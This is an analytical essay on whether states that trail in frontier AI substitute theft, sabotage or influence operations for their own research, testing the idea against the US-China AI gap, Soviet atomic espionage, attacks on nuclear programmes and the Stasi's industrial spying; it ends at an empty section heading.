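# Do states that fall behind in frontier AI turn to theft, sabotage and influence operations?

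## What it would mean for a state to substitute theft, sabotage or influence

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. These models can write software, do mathematics and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. As of late 2026, American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the strongest ones. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai are some months behind, and most states build nothing comparable. The leader is the state whose developers have the most capable models, currently the United States, and a laggard is a rival whose developers trail the leader's, such as China.

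American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of keeping up partly by theft. The accusation is an example of a broader idea, that a state losing a technology race stops trying to develop the technology faster and instead steals from the leader or tries to slow it down. Whether this is true matters for the stability of the race. A race is stable to the degree that rivals have no pressing reason to attack each other, rush development or cut safety work.

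### What a frontier model takes

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, which is why they are worth stealing. Producing them takes specialised chips, skilled staff, data and a lot of money.

Chips matter most. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes how models get steadily better as developers use more computing power to train them, a pattern that drives the industry. Training the largest current models took more than ten billion times as much computing as training the largest models of 2010. Since late 2024 developers have also improved results by letting models reason longer before answering, which also takes computing power, so a country with more chips has an advantage in using AI as well as in training it.

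Analysts count chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that Google holds about 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Five American companies together own over 70 percent.

China's share is much less certain. The Federal Reserve put it at 14 percent of high-end AI computing in October 2025, against 74 percent for the United States, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief from the advocacy group America First Policy Institute, cites an estimate that all Chinese owners together have a fifth of Google's computing power. That would be about 5 percent of the world's total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median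 estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, which implies about 2 million in all, or a tenth of the world's. The smuggling estimate alone ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so some disagreement among these figures is to be expected. They imply that the United States has somewhere between five and fifteen times China's computing power.

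The United States also has more money for AI than China, though the gap may be smaller than the headline figures suggest. Private AI investment came to $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). But Brookings notes that Alibaba alone plans to spend over $53 billion in three years, which is more per year than the entire Chinese figure. The $12.4 billion probably excludes most of what large companies spend on their own data centres, and it excludes state support such as cheap electricity.

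The two countries are closer in staff. Mahmood cites a 2022 estimate that about 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American companies earned their undergraduate degrees in China. Much of the data is text from the open internet, which anyone can collect. The exception is the output of a better model, which a developer can use for distillation, or training one model on another's answers so that it gains some of the other model's abilities.

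The United States and China are far ahead of every other state. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* charts Epoch's data up to August 2026 and finds that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated computing that went into frontier models. Russia and Iran share the small remainder with everybody else. States that are behind can still import AI. Mahmood writes that Iran attacked American forces in April 2026 with weapons that ran on Chinese AI.

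### How far behind is China?

People usually state the gap in months, meaning how long ago the leader first had a model as good as the laggard's best model today. Estimating this requires a common scale for comparing models and a way to convert differences on that scale into time.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, borrows its scale from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

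p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has an even chance. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the test results at once, and stretches the scale so that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. In April 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro came out at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260. A difference of 460 points means odds about 14 times as good, so where V4 Pro has an even chance, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 93 times in 100. The American model closest to V4 Pro was GPT-5, then about eight months old. Hence a lag of eight months.

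DeepSeek's own test results implied a lag of about two months. Its estimate and CAISI's could differ without either side cheating, because the measured gap depends on the test. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78. A test can't separate good models when they all get nearly full marks, and a public test's questions may have leaked into the training data. CAISI has a national interest in the answer, but it fixed its list of tests in advance, which limits its ability to pick flattering ones.

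The lag in months on this scale depends on how it is measured, because the top score rises in jumps as new models come out. Suppose the best American model scores 140 in January and 150 in August, and a Chinese model scores 146 in December. The lag is four months measured from the American model just above it and eleven measured from the one just below. Measured from the date when a straight line between the two American scores reaches 146, it is about seven. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* defines all three measures and recommends the line, which seems right, but headlines seldom include the definition used.

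Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. Its capabilities index combines dozens of tests. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, puts the gap on that index at about 26 points in September 2023, about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and about 9 by November 2025. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 158. The American frontier has been rising by roughly 15 points a year, so that five-point gap is equivalent to about four months.

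*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap had shrunk to around 3 percent. This doesn't necessarily mean the two countries are nearly level. Bloomberg may well use a different scale, but on Epoch's, a 3 percent shortfall from a score of 163 is about five points, or a third of a year.

The gap also depends on the skill. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Kimi K3 beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in a ranking for front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government test, found that K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached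 step 28.5. Across a wider set of hacking skills, UK AISI put recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, four to seven months behind, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a six-month gap, matching a Chinese model from June 2026 with an American one from December 2025.

Recent estimates of how far Chinese models trail the frontier still differ. In October, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that the gap was two to three months. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put it at up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Four to nine months seems a fair range for late 2026, with a smaller gap in some kinds of coding and a larger one in long tasks that a model must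 finish alone. These estimates cover only released models. The gap may be different for models that companies keep in-house, and JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* points out that neither companies nor governments have much incentive to disclose what those models can do.

### Rising, or pulling the leader back

A state that is behind in AI can narrow the gap by advancing itself or by holding its rival back. Acquisition does the first, and means getting a rival's technology without the rival's consent, by spying, hacking, smuggling or copying. In January 2026, for example, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets from Google. According to Mahmood, Ding took them in 2022 and 2023 and meant them for Chinese companies and China's national AI programme.

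Disruption means slowing the leader's work so that it loses ground. For example, an intruder might break into a developer's servers and delete the saved states of a half-trained model, so that the developer has to repeat months of work. Mahmood lists this among the things China might do later but cites no actual case. Disruption also includes preventive attacks, which aim to stop a rival from gaining a capability, and covert influence operations, which try to sway a foreign public while hiding who is behind them. Such an operation might stir up opposition to a new data centre.

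Some cases are hard to classify. Mahmood counts the requirement that DeepSeek's researchers hand in their passports as a way of slowing America down. This is a doubtful example, because a country that keeps its engineers at home is mostly protecting its own work. The American export controls on advanced chips, in force since 2022, do slow a rival, but they do so openly and by law, so they fall outside the definition of disruption used here.

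Theft helps a state only if it has absorptive capacity, the skills, equipment and organisation needed to use knowledge taken from others. Stolen model weights, for example, are useless without chips to run them on, and even a working copy only matches the model the leader had some months earlier. Sabotage and influence operations require no AI industry, so they are open to states that could never build a frontier model.

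### Four tests

A state substitutes theft, sabotage or influence when it uses them more because it is behind, and in place of its own research and investment. Mahmood claims outright that China does this: "its weaknesses outstrip its abilities, so it has turned to illegitimate means". The claim holds for states in general only if four things are true.

1. States use these means more as the gap grows.
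2. The means replace the state's own effort and do not merely add to it.
3. Leaders use them less than laggards do.
4. Other states that are behind use them too.

Testing whether states turn to theft, sabotage and influence operations more as the gap grows requires a record of both over time. Epoch's index provides a decent record of the gap, but there is no similar record of the operations, because they are secret and the public learns only of those that somebody caught and chose to disclose. Ding was convicted about three years after the thefts. SCSP counts at least 44.8 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models that Anthropic attributes to four Chinese companies, but warns that these are one company's allegations and that nobody has independently verified them. If the count rises from one disclosure to the next, that could mean more copying or better detection. Successful theft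 also closes the gap, so heavy theft could coincide with a small gap, which would reverse the expected correlation.

Replacement is even harder to show, since it depends on what a state would have spent had it not stolen. China has clearly not given up on its own effort. Mahmood's brief argues that China depends on theft, but it also describes vouchers for computing time and electricity subsidies of up to half the bill for large data centres. Its main argument for dependence is that Chinese models have stayed a steady few months behind, which looks like a cycle of copying and release. But a range of four to 14 months isn't very steady, and a follower that only read the leader's papers and studied its products might trail at a similar distance. As SCSP puts it, "Convergence does not establish causation." Just Security adds that how much a lab gains from distillation probably depends on how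 well it can work the data into its own training. If so, a state that cut its own research would get less from what it took.

Whether leaders behave better is hard to judge because the leader's side makes most of the accusations. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs, writes that they have stayed close through loopholes in export controls and through distillation. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) responds that distillation is a widely accepted industry technique, but Fudan, a university in Shanghai, isn't neutral either. Just Security concedes that American labs trained their own models on data scraped from the internet, perhaps unlawfully in many cases. A leader also has its own reason to spy, since it wants to know how close the others are. Even if the United States did sabotage less, that wouldn't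 necessarily show that leaders behave better, because a state that can hold back its rival with export controls has less need of sabotage.

All four tests are about states, while much of the evidence is about companies. Mahmood links the two by citing Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, which requires citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work. But the law does not show that the state asked any company for help. Chinese developers also have commercial motives that would exist under any government. Z.ai, a leading developer, had revenue of $105 million in 2025 by CAISI's figures, about a quarter of what a single large training run may have cost in 2024. Counting a company's act as its government's requires some sign that the government directed it, paid for it or at least knowingly tolerated it.

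Almost every state is behind in frontier AI, but only a handful have been publicly accused of stealing weights or attacking data centres. If being behind were enough, well over a hundred governments would be doing so. Most of the others have easier options. They can buy access to American models or download Chinese ones. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from a public website and ran them on its own servers, and any government with enough chips can do the same. The theory that falling behind leads states to these operations therefore has to include other conditions, perhaps hostility toward the leader, exclusion from what it sells, or a capable intelligence service. With each added condition, the gap itself explains less, and with enough of them the theory describes only China.

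Looking at fields where a state is ahead can help show whether it acts out of hostility or because it has fallen behind. China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web. If Chinese spies target American robot makers as eagerly as they target American AI labs, then China's lag in AI explains little of their spying on the labs.

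## Nuclear weapons: who stole and who attacked, since 1941

People most often compare the AI race with the race for the atomic bomb. The atomic race is a good test case because its record is long and much of it is now public. Historians have read the Soviet files on what spies sent to Moscow, and political scientists have collected the cases in which one state attacked another's nuclear sites.

### What Soviet spies took

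Britain was ahead at first. In July 1941 the MAUD Committee, a group of British physicists, reported that a bomb was feasible with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium, which is uranium with an increased share of the isotope that splits most easily. Britain gave the report to the United States, whose Manhattan Project later built the bomb. John Cairncross, a British official and Soviet spy, passed the report to the Soviet Union that October. The historian David Holloway says in *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018) that the Soviet Union did nothing with it. German troops were advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that information this good was a trap.

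Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, read the MAUD report that autumn and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought. The most valuable intelligence came later from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. He sent data on plutonium, the other possible bomb material, which Soviet scientists couldn't measure because they had none. Some plutonium atoms split on their own, so pushing two pieces together is too slow, and the bomb fizzles before they meet. The Americans solved this with implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the implosion bomb, and David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos, added a hand-drawn sketch, according to Sarah Pruitt of History.com.

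Kurchatov had to hide where the information came from. Many of his scientists assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems, and Kurchatov got a reputation for remarkable intuition. Yulii Khariton, who ran the weapons laboratory, told Holloway that the two of them chose to copy the American plutonium design because they were under pressure to work quickly. The Soviet Union tested its version in August 1949.

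The spies' reports were useful because Soviet physicists could understand and check them. Khariton and a colleague, Yakov Zeldovich, had calculated by 1941 that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium, close to the MAUD figure. They started from a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in Britain, had published openly. Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without espionage, but more slowly.

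The spies couldn't supply uranium, and in August 1945 the Soviet government didn't know where it would get enough for a bomb. A Soviet team had found 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany that year, and Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. By 1951 the bomb project employed over 600,000 people, about 500,000 of them in mining, prospecting and construction.

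### How much time the theft saved

American and Soviet estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet Union are close. Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1950 that Fuchs had saved it one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov told an interviewer that the spies had saved one or two years at most, according to an account published by Salon (2017). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a more recent estimate of six months to two years.

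Both the spies and the scientists had reasons to exaggerate their own part. In the 1990s former Soviet intelligence officers claimed that their information was behind the success, and the offended scientists published secret records to show how much they had worked out themselves. But Kurchatov had written at the time that espionage let the project "bypass many very labor-intensive phases" (quoted by the Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). Two years is probably near the upper limit of the time espionage saved. Moscow had the bomb's design in 1945 but tested a copy only four years later, two years after Kurchatov's original target date. Much of that time was spent waiting for plutonium, and one reactor fault alone caused a year's delay.

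The Soviet case supports the idea that states that are behind steal, but not that theft replaces their own effort. During the war the Soviet Union spied a great deal and had only a small project, with perhaps 1,000 people in early 1945, but it was fighting for survival and had few people to spare. After the United States bombed Hiroshima, Stalin told Kurchatov not to spare any expense, and within six years the workforce had grown several hundredfold. The timing also makes it doubtful that the gap caused the spying. Cairncross, one of the agents Moscow already had in Britain for other purposes, came across the MAUD report and delivered it almost a year before Stalin ordered any work on a bomb.

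### Sabotage by the side that was ahead

There is no well-known Soviet attempt to sabotage the Manhattan Project. This is weak evidence that none took place, since sabotage can look like an ordinary breakdown and the spying itself came to light only through decrypted cables and confessions. Still, the Soviet Union had good reasons not to try. It was allied with the United States until 1945, and sabotage could have exposed its spies. It would also have delayed the work that Moscow was copying. A state that steals successfully from the leader benefits from the leader's progress, at least until it can manage alone. An AI company that trains its models on the answers of a rival's models benefits from the rival's progress in the same way.

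The United States, which was ahead, tried to hold the Soviet Union back by keeping uranium out of its hands. At the end of the war, American troops removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that the Soviet Union was due to occupy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, also had bombers attack a plant near Berlin that had made uranium metal for the German programme. Holloway writes that Soviet intelligence knew about both actions. In December 1945 Groves claimed that the United States controlled about 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium. The policy failed because uranium turned out to be common, and the Soviet Union found large deposits in East Germany.

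### From Norwegian heavy water to Stuxnet

The Allies carried out the first attacks on a nuclear programme, against Germany's. German scientists had designed their reactors around heavy water, which slows neutrons down, and their only source was a plant in occupied Norway. British commandos tried to reach it in 1942 and failed. Norwegian saboteurs working with the Allies had more success, and in November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the plant. That raid set production back by a few months, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. When Germany tried to move the remaining heavy water in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry. The Allies were far ahead by then but didn't know it, and they attacked partly because they feared being behind. This suggests that a state's beliefs about the gap can matter more than the actual gap.

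Osirak was a research reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied to Iraq. Iranian jets damaged it slightly in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran. Israel, which has never declared its own nuclear weapons, destroyed it in June 1981. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France then refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme any further. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts this refusal as an indirect benefit of the raid.

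Whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb is disputed. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* that it brought one closer. In her account, Iraq wanted the reactor to build know-how, not to make bomb material, and the attack provoked a much more focused weapons effort that had Iraq on the threshold of a bomb by 1991. The two views are compatible, since the raid could have closed one route to a bomb and given Saddam Hussein a stronger reason to fund another. But Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, and nobody knows how far a less determined programme with a working reactor would have got.

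Braut-Hegghammer also suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target is. A state that has barely started may decide that rebuilding costs too much, while one that can already make its own bomb material can rebuild sooner and has a new reason to want the bomb.

Iran was further along when Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, hit its enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant used thousands of centrifuges, whose fast-spinning rotors separate the lighter uranium isotope from the heavier one. Stuxnet infected the controllers that set the rotors' speed. It raised the speed from the normal 1,064 turns per second to 1,410 for 15 minutes, and about four weeks later slowed the rotors almost to a stop for 50 minutes. Meanwhile, it showed the operators recordings of normal readings. An earlier version closed valves so that gas pressure built up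 inside the centrifuges.

Iran removed about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of its total, around the start of 2010, and outside analysts suspect that the Stuxnet worm had broken many of them. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted responsibility. American officials estimated that it delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years. That estimate may be too high, because Iran soon replaced the machines and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

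Some states have attacked nuclear scientists. In *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists*, Jordan and Whitlark collected nearly 100 cases from 1944 to 2025, involving scientists from nine national programmes. They attribute the most attacks to the United States and Israel, with others by Britain and the Soviet Union. The cases include captures and threats as well as injuries and killings, so they mix acquisition with disruption. When American and Soviet forces raced to seize German physicists in 1945, each side wanted to use their skills and deny them to others. The later cases are more clearly disruption. Attackers killed ten scientists from Iran's programme between 2007 and early 2025, and Israel killed at least 14 in June 2025. Jordan and Whitlark doubt that killing scientists can stop a programme, since Iran may have thousands more.

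### The strikes on Iran

On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign, and the United States joined in with strikes on Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. But the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought they had set it back "maybe a few months", according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*.

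Later American estimates of the delay were a little higher, at about half a year. Before the strikes, intelligence agencies thought that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, and afterwards in nine months to a year, according to Reuters' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026). The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and a truce halted the fighting in early April. In early May the estimate was still nine months to a year. American forces had mostly bombed other targets, and much of what remained of the nuclear programme was probably too deep underground to reach.

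The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, rated the attacks as more effective. It found in May 2026 that they had seriously damaged Iran's ability to turn uranium into a weapon (Vilches Arguello, 2026, *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*). The institute's head, David Albright, told Reuters that the killing of scientists had made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. This could be true even if the time Iran needs to build one has hardly changed.

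The strikes also made the programme harder to monitor. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. International inspectors can no longer verify where it is, and Iran has not let them into the bombed sites since June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day after Iran declared it, but the bombing started that day. In November 2026 they still didn't know exactly where the plant was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggests that Iran may also want a bomb more than before.

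### What predicts an attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, gathered all the cases they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. Their statistical tests found this was more likely when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when the target's government was highly autocratic, and when the two states' foreign policy interests conflicted. All three factors make a rival's bomb seem more threatening, but none measures which state is ahead.

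Attacks are rare. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) counts 16 between 1942 and 2007. Plans that were never carried out are fairly common, and Fuhrmann describes at least seven pairs of states in which one seriously considered an attack before 2000 but held back. President Kennedy's government discussed using tactical nuclear weapons or Taiwanese saboteurs against China's programme. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant and called it off at the last minute.

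The 2010 study found that fear of military retaliation does not deter states from attacking nuclear programmes, and that fear of international condemnation doesn't seem to either. But Fuhrmann's own case histories include several examples of restraint. The United States left Chinese and North Korean sites alone partly because the likely military consequences looked too severe, and India worried about condemnation. With so few attacks in the data, most of them during wars, a statistical test could easily miss a moderate effect. The finding does show that the prospect of retaliation does not reliably protect a nuclear programme. It offers little evidence about nuclear retaliation, because none of the targets had nuclear weapons.

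In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran's nuclear sites was less likely than the press implied, because Iran had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States. Iran and Israel fired on each other's territory in 2024, and Israel attacked the nuclear sites in 2025. The forecast was wrong, but the events fit the theory behind it, that such attacks are more likely between countries that have fought each other directly. Fuhrmann and Kreps also warned that bombing would not achieve much, because Iran had spread out its facilities, might have secret ones and had the experts to rebuild.

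*Attacking the Atom* finds that peacetime bombing generally delayed the target's nuclear programme modestly and that wartime bombing did less, often because the attacks missed or the attacker didn't know where the important sites were. The successful attacks came long before the target was close to a bomb, which is also when an attack is hardest to justify under international law.

### Do laggards steal and leaders attack?

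The simplest reading of this history is that the state that is behind steals, while its stronger or equal rivals attack it. Most of the main attacks on nuclear sites did come from stronger or equal rivals.

| Years | Attacker | Target | Attacker's position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–44 | Allies | Germany | Ahead, without knowing it | Heavy water production delayed by months |
| 1980 | Iran | Iraq | Roughly level | Minor damage to Osirak |
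| 1981 | Israel | Iraq | Ahead | Osirak destroyed |
| From 1984 | Iraq | Iran | Roughly level | Damage to an unfinished power plant at Bushehr |
| 1991 | United States | Iraq | Ahead | Heavy damage, but some sites missed |
| 1991 | Iraq | Israel | Behind | Missiles missed |
| 2007 | Israel | Syria | Ahead | Reactor heavily damaged |
| Around 2010 | United States and Israel (not admitted) | Iran | Ahead | About 1,000 centrifuges lost |
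| 2025–26 | United States and Israel | Iran | Ahead | Delay of about half a year |
| 2026 | Iran | Israel | Behind | No known damage to the nuclear site |

The evidence that states steal when they fall behind is thinner, because it rests mostly on the Soviet case. Many states that were behind bought the technology they needed, which left them with much less need to steal it. Iraq got its reactor from France, West Germany helped Iran build Bushehr, and India used a research reactor supplied by Canada for its first nuclear test in 1974.

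The Fuhrmann and Kreps dataset also can't show whether, or how often, laggards attack leaders, because it covers only targets without nuclear weapons and so leaves out every attack on a nuclear-armed leader. A few cases in the dataset come close, such as Egypt's plans to destroy Israel's nuclear centre at Dimona in 1967, when, by Fuhrmann's account, Israel did not yet have the bomb. Outside the dataset, Libya wanted to hit Dimona after the Osirak raid but couldn't find a partner, and Iraq fired Scud missiles at it in 1991.

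In March 2026, hours after a strike on Natanz, Iranian missiles hit the Israeli towns of Dimona and Arad and seriously injured at least seven people (Fortune, 2026). Iran called the attack retaliation for the Natanz strike, which Israel denied carrying out (Al-Monitor, 2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency had no indication of damage to the nuclear centre near Dimona (L'Orient Today, 2026).

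States that are behind sometimes want to attack the leader, but they often lack the means. Iraq and Iran both fired on Dimona when they were already at war and under bombardment. Neither attack looks much like an attempt to catch up in a technology race.

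## What technology theft did for states that were behind, 1970 to 2019

East Germany spied on West German industry for decades, across most of what a modern economy makes, whereas the Soviet atomic project was one case of theft in one field. Many of the East German files survived, and *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) matches them to figures on industrial output. It gives the best estimate so far of what a state that was behind gained by stealing.

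### The Stasi's files

A Western embargo gave East Germany a reason to steal technology besides being behind. Soon after the Second World War, the United States and its allies restricted exports of weapons technology to communist countries, and they later added many civilian goods with possible military uses. The Stasi, East Germany's ministry for state security, relied on informants in Western companies to get around the embargo. Most were engineers or other mid-level salaried staff.

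East German companies sent the Stasi lists of technology they wanted. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann of Carl Zeiss Jena, an optics and electronics company, asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. In 1988 several sources delivered parts of what he had requested, according to Glitz and Meyersson's 2017 draft. The Stasi also had a branch office inside the company. The state clearly directed this theft, whereas in most modern cases a state's role has to be inferred.

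The Stasi's database lists 189,725 reports from 1968 to 1989. Each entry has a date, the informant's code name and a few keywords. Glitz and Meyersson took the 2,000 most common keywords and assigned as many as they could to 16 industries. A report with the keywords "electrochemistry", "optoelectronics" and "crystal growing", for example, counted towards both chemicals and electronics. Some reports, such as one on military hygiene, matched no industry. They could match 151,627 reports to at least one industry. About 100,000 of those concerned computers, office machines and electronics, and "IBM" was the 29th most common keyword.

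### What the reports did for productivity

To see whether the reports helped, Glitz and Meyersson needed a measure of technology. They used total factor productivity, which is the part of output that the amount of labour and capital doesn't explain. The standard formula is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is an industry's output, K its machines and buildings, L its workers and α the share of output that goes to the owners of capital. A is total factor productivity. If two factories have the same workers and machines and one makes twice as much, its A is twice as high. Better technology raises A, but so does better management or a steadier supply of parts, so A is only a rough measure of technology, especially in a planned economy with frequent shortages.

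They then estimated, for each industry,

change in ln(A_West / A_East) = ρ × (reports ÷ output) + other factors

The left side of the equation is the change in the productivity gap over three years, on a logarithmic scale, and the reports are those that arrived in the three years before. In the published version ρ is −0.052, so spying narrowed the gap. A fairly typical difference in the data, an extra 1.4 reports per million euros of output, narrowed it by about 7 percent.

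This could be a coincidence of timing. The Stasi might have placed spies in industries that East Germany was about to modernise anyway. Or West German companies might have invented more in some years, which would have widened the gap while giving spies more to steal, hiding part of the benefit of spying. Glitz and Meyersson address some of this by comparing each industry with itself over time and adjusting for patent applications and the initial size of the gap.

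They also look for changes in reporting that had nothing to do with the Stasi's plans. Informants were hard to move, because most had technical training and a career at one company. Reports from informants already active in 1970 therefore depended little on what the Stasi wanted in later years. Other informants stopped reporting, perhaps because they retired or lost their jobs, and the industries they had covered then got fewer reports. Estimates based on either group show a larger effect than the simple comparison does. The 2017 draft also tested whether the same reports were associated with productivity in 18 other countries, mostly Western, that never saw them. Taken together, those countries showed no effect.

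The evidence that spying raised productivity is still weaker than the headline result suggests. The study covers only 16 industries, and with so few, ordinary statistical tests make results look more certain than they are. After correcting for this, Glitz and Meyersson find that the main estimate holds up well, but they report p-values of about 0.15 for both estimates based on groups of informants. If spying had no effect, each estimate would be at least this large about 15 percent of the time. Spying probably did raise East German productivity, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

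According to the published article, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War without industrial espionage. Measured from that lower level, spying raised the ratio by about 15 percent (13.3 ÷ 86.7), which is the figure in the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020). For example, if East German productivity was 40 percent of the West German level, it would have been just under 35 percent without the Stasi's spying.

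The association's summary estimates the gain at roughly 10 billion euros a year. The last head of the Stasi's foreign branch told a parliamentary committee that the branch spent about 17.5 million East German and 13.5 million West German marks a year on operations in the late 1980s. Even if the true costs were many times higher, theft was a very cheap way to get technology.

Technology theft did not let East Germany catch up, though. In electronics, where the Stasi concentrated its effort, West German productivity grew faster throughout the period, and the gap widened by an average of about 3.5 percent every three years. Without spying, East Germany would probably have fallen even further behind.

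### Few reports mattered, and only some industries could use them

Most of the gain came from a small number of good reports. From 1980 the Stasi graded some of the material it received, and only 2.8 percent of the graded reports got the top mark. In the 2017 draft, the top-graded reports had by far the largest effect on productivity, while the "average" ones, about two thirds of the total, had no detectable effect. Reports with low marks also seemed to help, so either the Stasi's graders were poor judges or some of these results are noise.

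The volume of theft is therefore a poor measure of its value. Ten thousand ordinary documents may matter less than one description of a manufacturing step that rivals have failed to work out.

Spying also helped most in industries where East Germany was already close to the West German level. The draft found no clear effect in the industries that were furthest behind. Glitz and Meyersson attribute this to absorptive capacity, the ability to make use of outside knowledge. Engineers who nearly understand a process can use a stolen report to fill in the missing step, but those who are far behind lack the machines and materials needed to apply it. Companies build much of this capacity by doing their own research.

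### Spying in place of research

Spying also seems to have reduced East Germany's own research. When an industry received more stolen information, it applied for fewer patents over the next three years, with an estimated drop of roughly one application for every seven extra reports. This is the most direct evidence that theft replaces a state's own effort instead of adding to it.

Glitz and Meyersson had to use patent applications because no consistent figures exist for East German research spending by industry. But an engineer who spends a year copying an IBM chip does skilled technical work and has little to patent at the end, so some of the fall in patent applications may come from engineers switching from inventing to copying, with total spending unchanged. That would still be substitution, but a milder form than closing laboratories.

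The historian Kristie Macrakis argues that East Germany's programme failed because the secrecy needed for high-tech spying conflicts with the openness needed for good science. She also argues that East German innovation suffered as more resources went into stealing. The productivity figures suggest that this judgement is too harsh for the period up to 1989. But a programme that displaces research also erodes a state's ability to use what it steals, and twenty years of data may be too short to show the full damage.

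The record gives less support to the idea that states steal more as they fall further behind. The annual number of reports fell from 12,145 in 1971 to 6,740 in 1979, then rose to 15,658 in 1988. In the 2017 draft, the average productivity gap grew in the 1970s and shrank in the 1980s. So East Germany stole less as it fell behind and more as it caught up, as one would expect if theft narrows the gap. The draft attributes much of the spying to the embargo, which the West tightened after Ronald Reagan became president in 1981.

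West Germany, which was ahead, seems to have done little industrial spying in return. Glitz and Meyersson found no sign of it on any meaningful scale, and West Germany could buy what it needed on the world market. Western services did spy on East Germany's politics and military. The Stasi's files became public because the East German state collapsed, and the West German services' files were never opened in this way.

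### The Soviet programme and the Farewell leak

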